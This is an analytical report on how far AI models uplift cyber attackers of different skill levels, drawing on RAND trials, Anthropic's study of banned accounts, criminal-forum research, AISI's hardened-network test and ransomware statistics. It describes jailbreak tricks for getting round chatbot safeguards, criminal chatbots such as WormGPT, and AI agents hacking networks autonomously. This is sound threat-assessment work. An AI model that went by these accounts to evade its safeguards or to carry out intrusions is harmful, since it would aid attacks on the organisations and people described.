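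It is even harder to tell whether novices gained more than technical participants, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of all four groups. If technical participants went from 50 to 55 percent, novices would have gained 13 points more than they did, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. A trial would need around 1,700 people, more than ten times as many as RAND had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The RAND result is therefore compatible with novices gaining much more than technical participants, or less.

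The difficulty of the chains also complicates the comparison. Technical participants who would have finished the easiest chain without a model could not improve their completion rate. On the harder chains, someone using a model might get nine-tenths of the way instead of a tenth, and the completion rate would still be zero. Completion rates could therefore show a gain only on the easiest chain, where technical participants probably had the least room to improve.

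The speed figures leave out everyone who failed to finish. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they probably took longer than the strong novices who finished without it, which would lower the measured speed-up. The true speed-up for a novice of given talent may therefore be more than 2.2.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic knowledge, or the motivation to carry on, more than a steady advantage at every step. Outside the laboratory, this uplift would probably increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than their chance of success. The researchers therefore advise AI companies to avoid enabling would-be attackers, and businesses to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

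Refusals also held participants back. Models refused a request from half of those with AI access, and about 16 people, a fifth of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much people gain from models with working safeguards. A novice who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would not have met these refusals, but the open models of 2025 were several months behind the closed ones.

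Even a much larger trial of this kind could not rank the three tiers. The trial had no operators from a leading intelligence service, and its technical participants were not a working ransomware gang. A gang starts with bought tools, stolen passwords and years of practice, so it has a quite different baseline from a technical person working alone on a puzzle. Both groups in the trial were probably in the low tier or on its border with the middle. The trial also measured completed challenges, which can't show how much harm each tier would do. A fair ranking would require people from every tier to use their usual tools on targets that matter to them, which would be hard to arrange because spies and criminals are unlikely to volunteer.

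### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and recorded 13,873 observations. These techniques include writing malware, disguising a file so that security software overlooks it, and listing the user accounts on a compromised network.

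The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to AI now doing highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Guru and colleagues add that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature and well-resourced operation.

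If they are right, AI has closed much of one gap between novices and experts. But nobody knows how many techniques these people used before they had Claude. Novices who ran other people's malware five years ago also used many techniques without understanding them, since a single ready-made program may disguise itself, steal passwords and send files out.

The company also found a shift towards the later stages of attacks. From the first half of the year to the second, account discovery rose 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration 6.2 percent, while phishing fell 8.6 percent and tool development 12 percent. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and medium-skill attackers using Claude for live operations as well as preparation. If novices had been confined to the early stages, this would be a real change in their ability.

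But the shift was small. Guru and colleagues call it subtle, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Over the whole year, 560 of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement. Most of these attackers, whatever their skill, still used AI to build tools before an attack rather than to move through a victim's network.

How the accounts were selected could also explain some of the similarity between novices and experts. Every attacker in the sample used Claude and got caught, so the experts among them may be the careless ones. Guru and colleagues then kept only the accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. Suppose half of all novices try 4 techniques and give up, while the other half try 16, for a true average of 10. If the accounts of those who give up have too little detail to analyse, the sample average will be 16, and novices will look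 much more like experts than they are.

Guru and colleagues had Claude grade each attacker's skill based on their prompts and use of tools. This is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of accounts, but it may overrate a beginner who pastes in an expert's prompt and underrate an expert who splits a job into small, routine requests. Such errors would make the groups' averages more alike.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of success. A novice could ask Claude for malware, a disguise for it and a phishing email, and never break into anything. An expert with one stolen password could empty a database using three or four techniques. GTG-1002, the state group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated low-risk.

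They therefore also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could help, and up to 30 on the actual or potential impact. The proportion of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The scoring could also explain some of it, because users of programming tools like Claude Code get more points. Attackers may have moved to those tools during the year for the same reasons as other users.

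When Guru and colleagues removed skill from these scores, its correlation with what remained was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that the attackers with the most uplift were not necessarily more skilled, but used Claude for more hands-on work inside networks. This counts against the view that skill largely determines who benefits. It doesn't support the claim that novices gain most either, because the correlation is positive.

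But the scores don't measure uplift in the sense of a change from a baseline. In a note on the formula, Guru and colleagues explain that a score indicates how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who builds working malware and never uses it can still score highly. This makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means that scores can rise without any rise in harm.

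### What novices say on criminal forums

The 832 accounts probably don't include novices who tried Claude briefly and gave up, but those novices might complain about it on a forum. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that touched on AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the study to July 2026.

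Low-skilled forum members got little out of AI coding tools. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh, who led the writing of the study, told a London conference that most members who experimented with AI lacked the basic technical skills to use it effectively for cybercrime. Experienced programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks like looking up an error message. One member warned that anyone who can't read code won't know which part of a program has broken, and will have trouble even asking the model to fix it.

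Ready-made scripts explain much of this. Forum members can get working attack code for free once it has lost some of its value, so a model that writes an equally good script adds nothing to what they could already do.

From 2023, sellers also offered chatbots supposedly built for crime, such as WormGPT. The forums were full of requests for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices succeeded with these tools. The apparent developers of one product eventually wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get equally good results by using a well-known trick to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. By late 2024 such tricks were harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold novices back.

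They also doubt that novices want an AI tutor. Many people join these forums for company and reputation, and learning from other hackers is part of the attraction. That could change with recruits who only want money, since they have no reason to care who teaches them.

AI was more useful to forum members who weren't hacking. They used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and talk to the targets of romance scams. Many of these schemes earn only a few hundred dollars a week and still take a lot of manual work. This partly supports the NCSC's forecast that the low tier's largest uplift would be in deceiving people, although the forums contained little discussion of successful fraud with cloned voices or faked video.

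These findings may not apply to all novices. The study covers only forums that anyone can join, not invitation-only groups, and a member who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers also could not count the novices AI had helped. They had an AI model sort the threads, and it put 106 under the heading of people overcoming a barrier, but they discarded its choices among such headings because almost all were wrong.

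Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were making novices into hackers, someone would be selling guides and tools to the rest, as happened with earlier innovations. They found almost no such market. This is a good argument about methods that need a special tool, but it is weaker for general AI agents. A novice can simply ask an ordinary commercial product to do the job, so there may be nothing to sell. The researchers themselves found that when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

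### Whether autonomous agents change the answer

If a script from a chatbot fails, the novice has to work out why. An agent can run the script, read the error message and try again. It therefore does much of the checking that forum members could not do. Skilled attackers can do this checking themselves, which gives them their advantage when they use chatbots.

For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in less than an hour, including those that nearly everyone in the trial had failed. Solving them all cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code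 could now do the same.

This makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice can do with current AI, though it is still a fair record of what people could do with 2025 chatbots. The new result is so far from the old one that the difference is clear without a significance test. It also came from publicly sold models, and by then Anthropic had already built a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

But in the second study the researchers, rather than novices, prompted the agents, and they knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise it. A real novice has to find a target, decide whether it is worth attacking and notice when the agent is wasting money on an approach that won't work. In one case an agent also built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money, so at least one of the results may make the agents look a little faster than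 they are.

No defender fought back, either. An agent can correct an error that produces a message, but it gets no message when it sets off an alarm with the victim's security team. Skilled intruders know which actions are likely to attract attention, while a novice may approve all of them. Sperisen and colleagues themselves think puzzles of this kind are becoming too easy to be informative, and call for tests with active defenders.

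Results from a hacking competition point the other way. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges run by Hack The Box. In it, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. If the teams chose whether to use agents, those that did may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also sells security training, so the finding that people still need skill suits its business. Still, the contest involved people using agents under pressure, which RAND's second study did not.

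The forum evidence from 2026 also suggests that skilled users gain more. From January, members adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and others found that they could not maintain programs they did not understand. Members mostly discussed using agents for routine administration and running bots. However, the models that solved RAND's challenges had been available for only a few months when this data ended on 10 July. Criminals are often slow to take up new methods, so the forums may not yet reflect what novices can do with these models.

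Novices may also be able to make up for some of their lack of skill with money. Models got further through AISI's simulated attacks when they could use more computing power, so a novice who cannot tell an agent what to try next can pay for it to try more things.

Agents therefore probably overturn the finding that novices cannot use AI for hacking, at least against unmonitored systems with known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. How much a novice gains depends on whether working attack code for the flaw is already on the forums. If it is, the agent saves him the trouble of finding and adapting it, but if there is none, the agent may let him do something he could not have done at all.

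If agents bring everyone to about the same level on poorly defended networks, novices will have the largest relative gain there because they start lowest. The gang may gain more on well-defended networks, where the agent needs guidance.

The harm AI adds through novices could also become much larger than it has been. In the earlier invented example comparing the tiers, the low tier's harm had to grow about a thousandfold to match the harm AI added in the middle tier. An agent that raised novices' chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percent and drew in ten times as many of them would be enough. The agents in RAND's second study make that rise in success believable for unpatched systems.

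The second change is less certain, because breaking in doesn't earn money on its own. A novice who gets into a company's network still has to find something worth stealing, persuade the victim to pay and turn the payment into cash. Since January 2026, forum members have regularly announced that they have finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they can't make money from it. Some novices will sell their access to a gang instead, so part of the gain from their AI will go to the middle tier. Others don't want money. A teenager who wipes a company's files for fun doesn't need to negotiate a ransom or launder it, so the agent may remove his only obstacle.

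## What intelligence agencies know about each tier

Judging an attacker's uplift from AI requires knowing what the attacker could do before. The prior capabilities of the leading state services are mostly secret, and most of the outsiders who know them work for rival intelligence agencies.

### How agencies watch rival services

An agency can intercept a rival service's communications, recruit someone who works there, break into its computers, or reason from its own experience of hacking. Interception works partly because stolen files have to travel from the victim to the thief, often through servers in several countries. An agency that can see one of those links may recognise the traffic and identify a victim who hasn't noticed the theft. A human source can provide details that the traffic doesn't contain, such as who ordered an operation and what it cost. In the case of the Soviet typewriters,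 the Americans started from a partner service's tip.

Agencies can learn the most from access to a rival's computers. Journalists in the Netherlands reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch reportedly took over a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' office, so they could see who came to work. They also reportedly warned the Americans when the group attacked the State Department. American prosecutors showed similar knowledge in 2018 when they charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the hacking of the Democratic Party. The prosecutors described phrases that someone had looked up on a GRU server about two hours before a supposedly independent hacker used them in a blog post.

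An agency with that sort of access could count a service's staff and time their work. If it kept watching as they started using AI, it could measure their uplift almost directly.

But agencies also miss a great deal. From March 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malware in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to get into nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered this that December, while investigating a breach of its own network. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* cites a warning the agency co-signed in February 2024 about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had compromised American infrastructure. The American agencies behind the warning said the group had been inside some of the networks for at least five years.

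An agency that learns mainly from the operations it catches may underestimate what a leading service can do without AI. It could then wrongly attribute the next impressive operation to AI.

### An agency's own methods and its adversary's

An agency that hacks knows how many people its own operations need, how long they take and how often they fail. This is good evidence of what is possible, because if one service can do something with 15 people, another with similar skills and money probably can too. It is much weaker evidence of what a rival does or what holds the rival back.

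Suppose an agency finds that a model halves the time its staff spend looking for software flaws. If that search takes 40 percent of the labour in an operation, the model saves 20 percent of the labour, and the same staff can run 25 percent more operations. A rival that gets most of the flaws it uses from elsewhere might spend only 10 percent of its labour on the search. The same model would save it 5 percent and let it run about 5 percent more operations.

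Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning of them. This may give Chinese intelligence services a supply of flaws that Western services lack. A British or American agency that assumed China's hackers worked as its own do could therefore overestimate how much they gain from using AI to find flaws.

Sometimes a rival uses an agency's own methods. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools about a year before those tools leaked. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an attack that used them. In such a case, the NSA would know how the tools worked, but not how many people the other side needed to run them.

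### Police inside the ransomware gangs

Agencies probably know criminals less well, because gangs are numerous and change their names, and their victims often keep quiet. After the FBI got into the network of the ransomware service Hive in 2022, the bureau's director said that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Official counts have the same gap. Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). If British victims were as reluctant to report attacks as Hive's, the true number would be about five times higher. The NCSC's picture of who the attackers are also depends on which victims it looks at. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, attributed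 three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical national infrastructure to hostile states. Computer Weekly adds that the agency dealt with 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Criminals would probably account for a much larger share of attacks on small manufacturers.

Police know some gangs very well because they have read the gangs' own records. The FBI spent about seven months inside Hive's network. It got into BlackCat, another ransomware service, through an informant who replied to an advertisement for affiliates and answered the gang's technical questions to its satisfaction.

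The LockBit operation revealed the most. On 20 February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and police from several other countries announced that they had taken over the gang's systems. These included the site where affiliates prepared their attacks and the public site where the gang posted stolen files. Investigators obtained the ransomware's source code, records of affiliates and negotiations, and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. The police and their partners also took down 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. LockBit's leader wrote that the police had probably got in because he had failed to update PHP, a common piece of web software.

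In May the NCA published figures from the seized records. LockBit had 194 affiliates up to the takedown:

| Furthest point reached | Affiliates |
|---|---|
| Joined but never built an attack | 46 |
| Built an attack but never negotiated with a victim | 29 |
| Negotiated but apparently never received a ransom | 39 |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 |

Well over half of the affiliates apparently made no money, although they all had access to working ransomware with a feared name. A model that could write ransomware would have been little use to them, because they needed help finding victims, breaking in or getting paid.

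The records also provide a rare measurement of criminal activity from before AI could do much hacking. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks, an average of about 47 for each of the 148 who built any, or 28 a year. Murray and colleagues assumed 200 attempts a year for each ransomware gang in their model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attacker may fail many times before he needs a copy of the ransomware, and many affiliates were active for only part of the period. If both are right, about one attempt in seven got as far as a build. That is compatible with the model's 6.4 percent chance of complete success, so the assumption of 200 attempts is less implausible than it looked.

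At least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation with LockBit. The records also changed what investigators knew about victims' payments. LockBit's servers still held stolen files that some victims had paid to have deleted. On the day of the takedown in February, the US Justice Department put the gang's ransoms at more than $120 million. In May, when it charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running LockBit, it raised the estimate to at least $500 million. Anyone using the February figure to judge AI uplift would have had a baseline less than a quarter of the later one.

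The NCA could also combine the records with other intelligence to learn things that a company called in by one victim could hardly have discovered. In October 2024 it identified one affiliate as a senior member of EvilCorp, the Russian gang that had offices and sick pay. It said that before 2019 Russian intelligence had tasked EvilCorp with attacks and espionage against NATO countries.

But the operation exposed only one gang at one time. LockBit was back online within days, and the records end before criminals had AI agents worth using. The police also chose which numbers to release, and they had a reason to pick ones that made LockBit look bad, because they wanted affiliates to leave. The numbers could still be accurate. Agencies and police therefore know a few gangs in more detail than other outsiders do, but often know little about the rest. To measure what AI has added since, they would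 need similar access to a gang today.

### How the NCSC forms a public judgement

The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with information from companies, academic work and public sources. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast seems to have been classified originally. When it was released, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

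Readers cannot tell how much each kind of source contributed. If the NCSC and CrowdStrike agree that skilled attackers use AI to save time, their agreement might be weak evidence, because the NCSC may have got the idea from CrowdStrike.

The analysts then state how likely each judgement is, using a scale that British intelligence assessors share. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability |
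|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The scale prevents a common misunderstanding, in which a writer uses "likely" to mean 60 percent and a minister takes it to mean 90. It also makes the forecasts easier to score. If the forecasts are accurate, about three in ten of the events the agency calls unlikely will happen, so one such event is weak evidence that its analysts were careless.

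The precision is easily lost in retelling. In November 2026, the NCSC published its annual review and a new forecast to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Constantin reports that the agency thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by then. Her article's headline omits the likelihood, and the summary in *NCSC Annual Review*, by the trade association techUK, gives only "likely", which is between five and 35 percentage points lower on the scale. The summary also says that states will be able to use AI in cyber operations by 2028, which they could already do in 2025, whereas the NCSC wrote that they would "routinely use" it.

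### Scoring the 2024 and 2025 forecasts

The January 2024 forecast covered two years, and the May 2025 one extends "to 2027". The table below separates what happened to real targets from what researchers have shown in tests.

| Forecast | Real attacks | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: no uplift in lateral movement for the low tier | Few clear cases by January 2026 | Agents did such work alone from early 2026 | Not clearly refuted in time, but obsolete soon after |
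| 2024: minimal uplift in lateral movement for the other tiers | Claude did much of it for GTG-1002 in September 2025 | None needed | Probably too low |
| 2024: good training data stays crucial "to 2025" | Attackers used ordinary commercial models in 2025 | None needed | Wrong if the period includes 2025 |
| 2025: AI highly likely to improve existing methods instead of creating new ones | Most successful attacks still use familiar methods | Models devised new techniques in a simulation | Right so far |
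| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | People directed the best-documented campaigns | Models took over a hardened network alone | Weakened, mainly by simulation |

The first forecast is hard to score. "No uplift" means none at all, so a single novice who got through a network with a chatbot's help would refute it. Such novices may well have existed by January 2026. Some may be among the banned accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, but Anthropic's published count doesn't separate novices from experts. The lone operator in Mexico doesn't refute the forecast, because he was already skilled. RAND's successful test of Claude Code came after the forecast expired, so it shows that the forecast soon stopped being useful but not that it was wrong at the time.

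The NCSC's second forecast was less accurate. In the case of GTG-1002, it underestimated AI's value to attackers who were already skilled. Nobody knows how far the group would have got without Claude, but Claude probably saved it more than a minimal amount of labour.

The third forecast failed because the NCSC, which knew a lot about attackers, misjudged how AI would develop. It believed that data was the main obstacle to automating reconnaissance, phishing and malware, so whoever had the best collection of malware and stolen files would gain most, which favoured states. AI companies then built general models that could write attack code and operate ordinary security tools, and GTG-1002 and the Mexican operator needed no training data of their own. The agency had assumed there would be no breakthrough in AI, but had said this assumption should stay under review.

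Agencies can also misjudge criminals. In the NCSC's announcement of the 2024 forecast, the NCA said that criminals had begun to sell generative AI as a service, "making improved capability available to anyone willing to pay". The services existed, but the NCA was probably wrong about their quality, since Hughes and colleagues found little sign that they helped novices. In the same announcement, the NCA said another kind of cybercrime was unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024, and none did.

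The fourth forecast has held up well. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest review began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, sending phishing messages or misusing valid accounts. All four methods were common before chatbots. However, the NCSC is partly judging its own forecast, and attackers who used unfamiliar methods may have gone undetected.

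### The Zero Energy test

The forecast about full automation could still prove right, but a result AISI published in December 2026 weakens it. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the one in its earlier 32-step test and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review the design. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

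AISI gave the models a goal and no instructions for reaching it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five such runs. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI had expected to use the test for several months, so the models' progress surprised specialists as well as forecasters.

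The NCSC had predicted that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", but the models attacked this network without a human attacker involved. However, AISI tested only part of a fully automated, end-to-end attack. The models didn't have to choose a victim, stay hidden for months or use stolen files. They started with a connection to the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let them skip part of the intended route. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to its alarms.

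Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, responded the same day in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. So the test may understate the danger to an ordinary company, though it provides little evidence about the danger to a ministry with good defenders.

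According to Help Net Security, AISI also did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. Taking over the same network with their help would be a new ability for a novice, who almost certainly could not have done it without them, but perhaps not for a leading intelligence service, which might have.

The speed of change makes any two-year forecast fragile. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were well ahead of both trends. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. In the statement that the NSA published in June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. According to TRT Haber,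 the NCSC now tells organisations that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. That includes the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025, which did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

### What outsiders cannot check

Some of the NCSC's most important judgements about the top tier come without evidence the public can examine. In its 2026 review, the agency named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thought it highly likely that China intended to. The agency may have strong evidence, such as an intercepted order or a source in a Chinese laboratory, and publishing it could expose the source. Or it may have inferred this from China's size and AI industry, as anyone could. Readers can't tell which, so they have to give the judgement some weight for the agency's record but no extra weight for secret evidence it might have.

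The tiers are also too broad to test some claims. A single rating for the NCSC's middle tier had to cover both North Korea's IT workers and the Akira gang. If one gained a lot and the other little, almost any rating could be defended afterwards. Phrases like "to 2025" also make claims hard to test, because they may or may not include 2025 itself.

The NCSC also chose a weak test of its forecast. It wrote in 2024 that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. But attacks can also increase because a gang recruits affiliates or a popular product has a serious flaw. By the end of that year, the annual review by the NCSC (2024) stated the forecast as fact, describing criminals as already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

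Agencies that hack also have an interest in keeping some software flaws secret. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign computers. When GCHQ finds a flaw, it has to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. In 2018 it published an account of how it decides, and it says its starting point is to disclose. The NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years. After its attack code for the flaw leaked in 2017, North Korean hackers used the code in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

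An intelligence agency can support a request for money by warning that AI helps hostile states, but a frank account of how much AI helps a leading service might reveal what the agency can do itself. An agency that uses AI in its own operations has probably measured how much it helps the top tier better than any outsider has, and it has strong reasons not to publish the result.

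## What incident responders and researchers of crime know about each tier

Police who seize a gang's servers learn a lot about that gang. Incident responders know less about each gang, because they see only what it did to one victim at a time. But they see many gangs and what those gangs are doing now.

### What an investigation reveals

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. One of the victim's computers was infected with FAKEUPDATES, a program that a criminal group spreads through websites and uses to download other malware. About 70 minutes later, a second group, which overlaps heavily with EvilCorp, started working inside the network. It destroyed the backups and ran ransomware on the victim's Windows computers and on the servers that manage its virtual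 machines.

Investigators could therefore tell how the intruders got in, that two groups had shared the work, how soon the second followed the first, and what the second did to make the victim pay. A baseline needs facts like these, but any one case could be unusual, so firms pool data from many cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and 13 percent of the cases involved ransomware.

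In 30 percent of the ransomware cases, the gang used access that another group had already gained, twice the share in 2024. Software flaws accounted for 27 percent, guessed passwords for 20 percent, and stolen passwords and compromised websites for 10 percent each.

The median ransomware intruder had been in the network for nine days when the victim found out. The median was 12 days when the victim's own staff discovered the intrusion and five when the gang announced itself. The five-day figure is the better guide to how long an attack takes, because in those cases the gang chose when to finish.

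Mandiant saw ransomware gangs use legitimate and commercial software much more often than malware. The two most common tools were RAR, which compresses files, making them easier to steal, and nltest, a Windows command that lists a network's central servers. A model that writes clever new malware adds little to work that gangs can do with such tools. However, the figures leave out what access sellers did before they handed access to the gangs, and sellers use more malware.

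### Negotiators, insurers and payment analysts

Ransom negotiators learn what a gang demands, what it accepts and whether it keeps its word. Coveware, which negotiates for victims and is owned by the backup software company Veeam, reports in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that 19 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 ended in payment, the lowest share it has recorded. Among victims who had lost data but could still use their systems, 15 percent paid.

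The average payment that quarter was $1.88 million and the median was $150,000. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a few very large payments caused most of the gap. A gang called Silent Ransom had been stealing confidential files from well-known law firms. Its members phoned employees posing as technical support, and some walked into the offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. The average is needed to estimate total harm because it includes the rare large payments, but those few payments helped push it up 176 percent in a single quarter.

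Insurers, unlike the other observers, can count the firms that were not attacked. A responder with 200 ransomware cases can't tell whether that is a lot, but an insurer that covers 50,000 firms and receives 200 claims in a year knows that one in 250 made a claim. Insurers also see the full cost of an attack, including lost business. But they often require decent security before covering a firm, so their customers are probably harder to attack than most firms.

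Analysts of cryptocurrency payments can estimate the total paid in ransoms. Most ransoms move across public ledgers, so anyone who knows which accounts belong to gangs can add up what arrives in them. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, a company that does this, traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025. The method misses accounts not yet linked to a gang, so the totals tend to grow as more are identified. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million.

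Forum researchers watch the lower end of the market. Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums recorded what ordinary members wanted from AI and what they complained about, information that no investigation of a successful attack would uncover.

### The Conti and Black Basta chats

Leaked chats show most directly how a gang sees its own work. In February 2022, days after the ransomware gang Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. They showed a business with dozens of salaried staff, managers who complained about them, and constant recruitment because people kept leaving. RUSI's Lyne and MacColl, who argue that money drives change in cybercrime more than technology does, compare such gangs to badly run technology start-ups.

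According to the chats, many of Conti's staff earned roughly $2,000 a month. Replacing 20 of them with AI would have saved about $480,000 a year. That would hardly have mattered to a gang that, by Chainalysis's estimate, took at least $180 million in 2021. Conti might have gained more from having fewer people to find, train and trust.

In February 2025 someone leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a gang that many researchers think grew partly out of Conti. The messages run from September 2023 to September 2024, when chatbots were widely available, whereas Conti's end before ChatGPT existed. Black Basta's members used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, fix code and rewrite malware in another programming language.

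The two leaks show similar criminals before and after they had AI, which is rare. A researcher could compare how long each gang took to write a tool or prepare an attack. The comparison would be rough because the gangs differed in size, the police were putting more pressure on criminals by 2023, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's. Chats also leak only from gangs that have made an enemy who has access to the chats.

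### Ransomware baseline figures for 2026

A survey can reach victims who never called a negotiator. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security company Sophos, of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, all hit by ransomware in the previous year. They had between 100 and 5,000 employees and answered between January and March 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives more of Chainalysis's figures, including a count of the attacks that gangs claimed, taken from the tracking service eCrime.ch.

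| Quantity | Figure | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks claimed by gangs | Up 50% | 2025 | eCrime.ch's count, in Computing |
| Median time in the network | 9 days | 2025 | Mandiant's investigations |
| Victims who paid | 19% | April to June 2026 | Coveware by Veeam's own cases |
| Victims who paid | 28% | 2025 | Chainalysis's estimate, in The Record |
| Victims who paid | About 27% | Year before early 2026 | Sophos' survey (calculated from its figures) |
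| Median payment | $150,000 | April to June 2026 | Coveware's own cases |
| Median payment | Nearly $60,000 | 2025 | Chainalysis's tracing, in Computing |
| Median payment | $769,000 | Year before early 2026 | Sophos' survey |
| Total payments | About $820 million | 2025 | Chainalysis's tracing, in The Record |
| Average recovery cost, without ransom | $1.7 million | Year before early 2026 | Sophos' survey |

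The largest of the three median payments is about 13 times the smallest, but all three could be correct because the sources cover different victims. Chainalysis can trace a small shop's ransom as easily as a large firm's. Coveware sees victims who thought a negotiator was worth hiring. Sophos surveyed only organizations with at least 100 employees, and relied on victims to remember what they paid and be willing to reveal it.

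Among the 1,214 organisations in the Sophos survey whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 percent paid and got data back. That is probably a fairer comparison with Coveware's 19 percent than the equivalent share of all 2,158 organisations, which is about 27 percent. In 41 percent of the attacks, the victim stopped the gang before it could encrypt anything, and few of those firms would have hired a negotiator. Part of the difference between the Sophos and Coveware figures may arise because Coveware has long advised victims to plan on not paying. Its clients have heard that advice, but many of the firms in the survey may not have.

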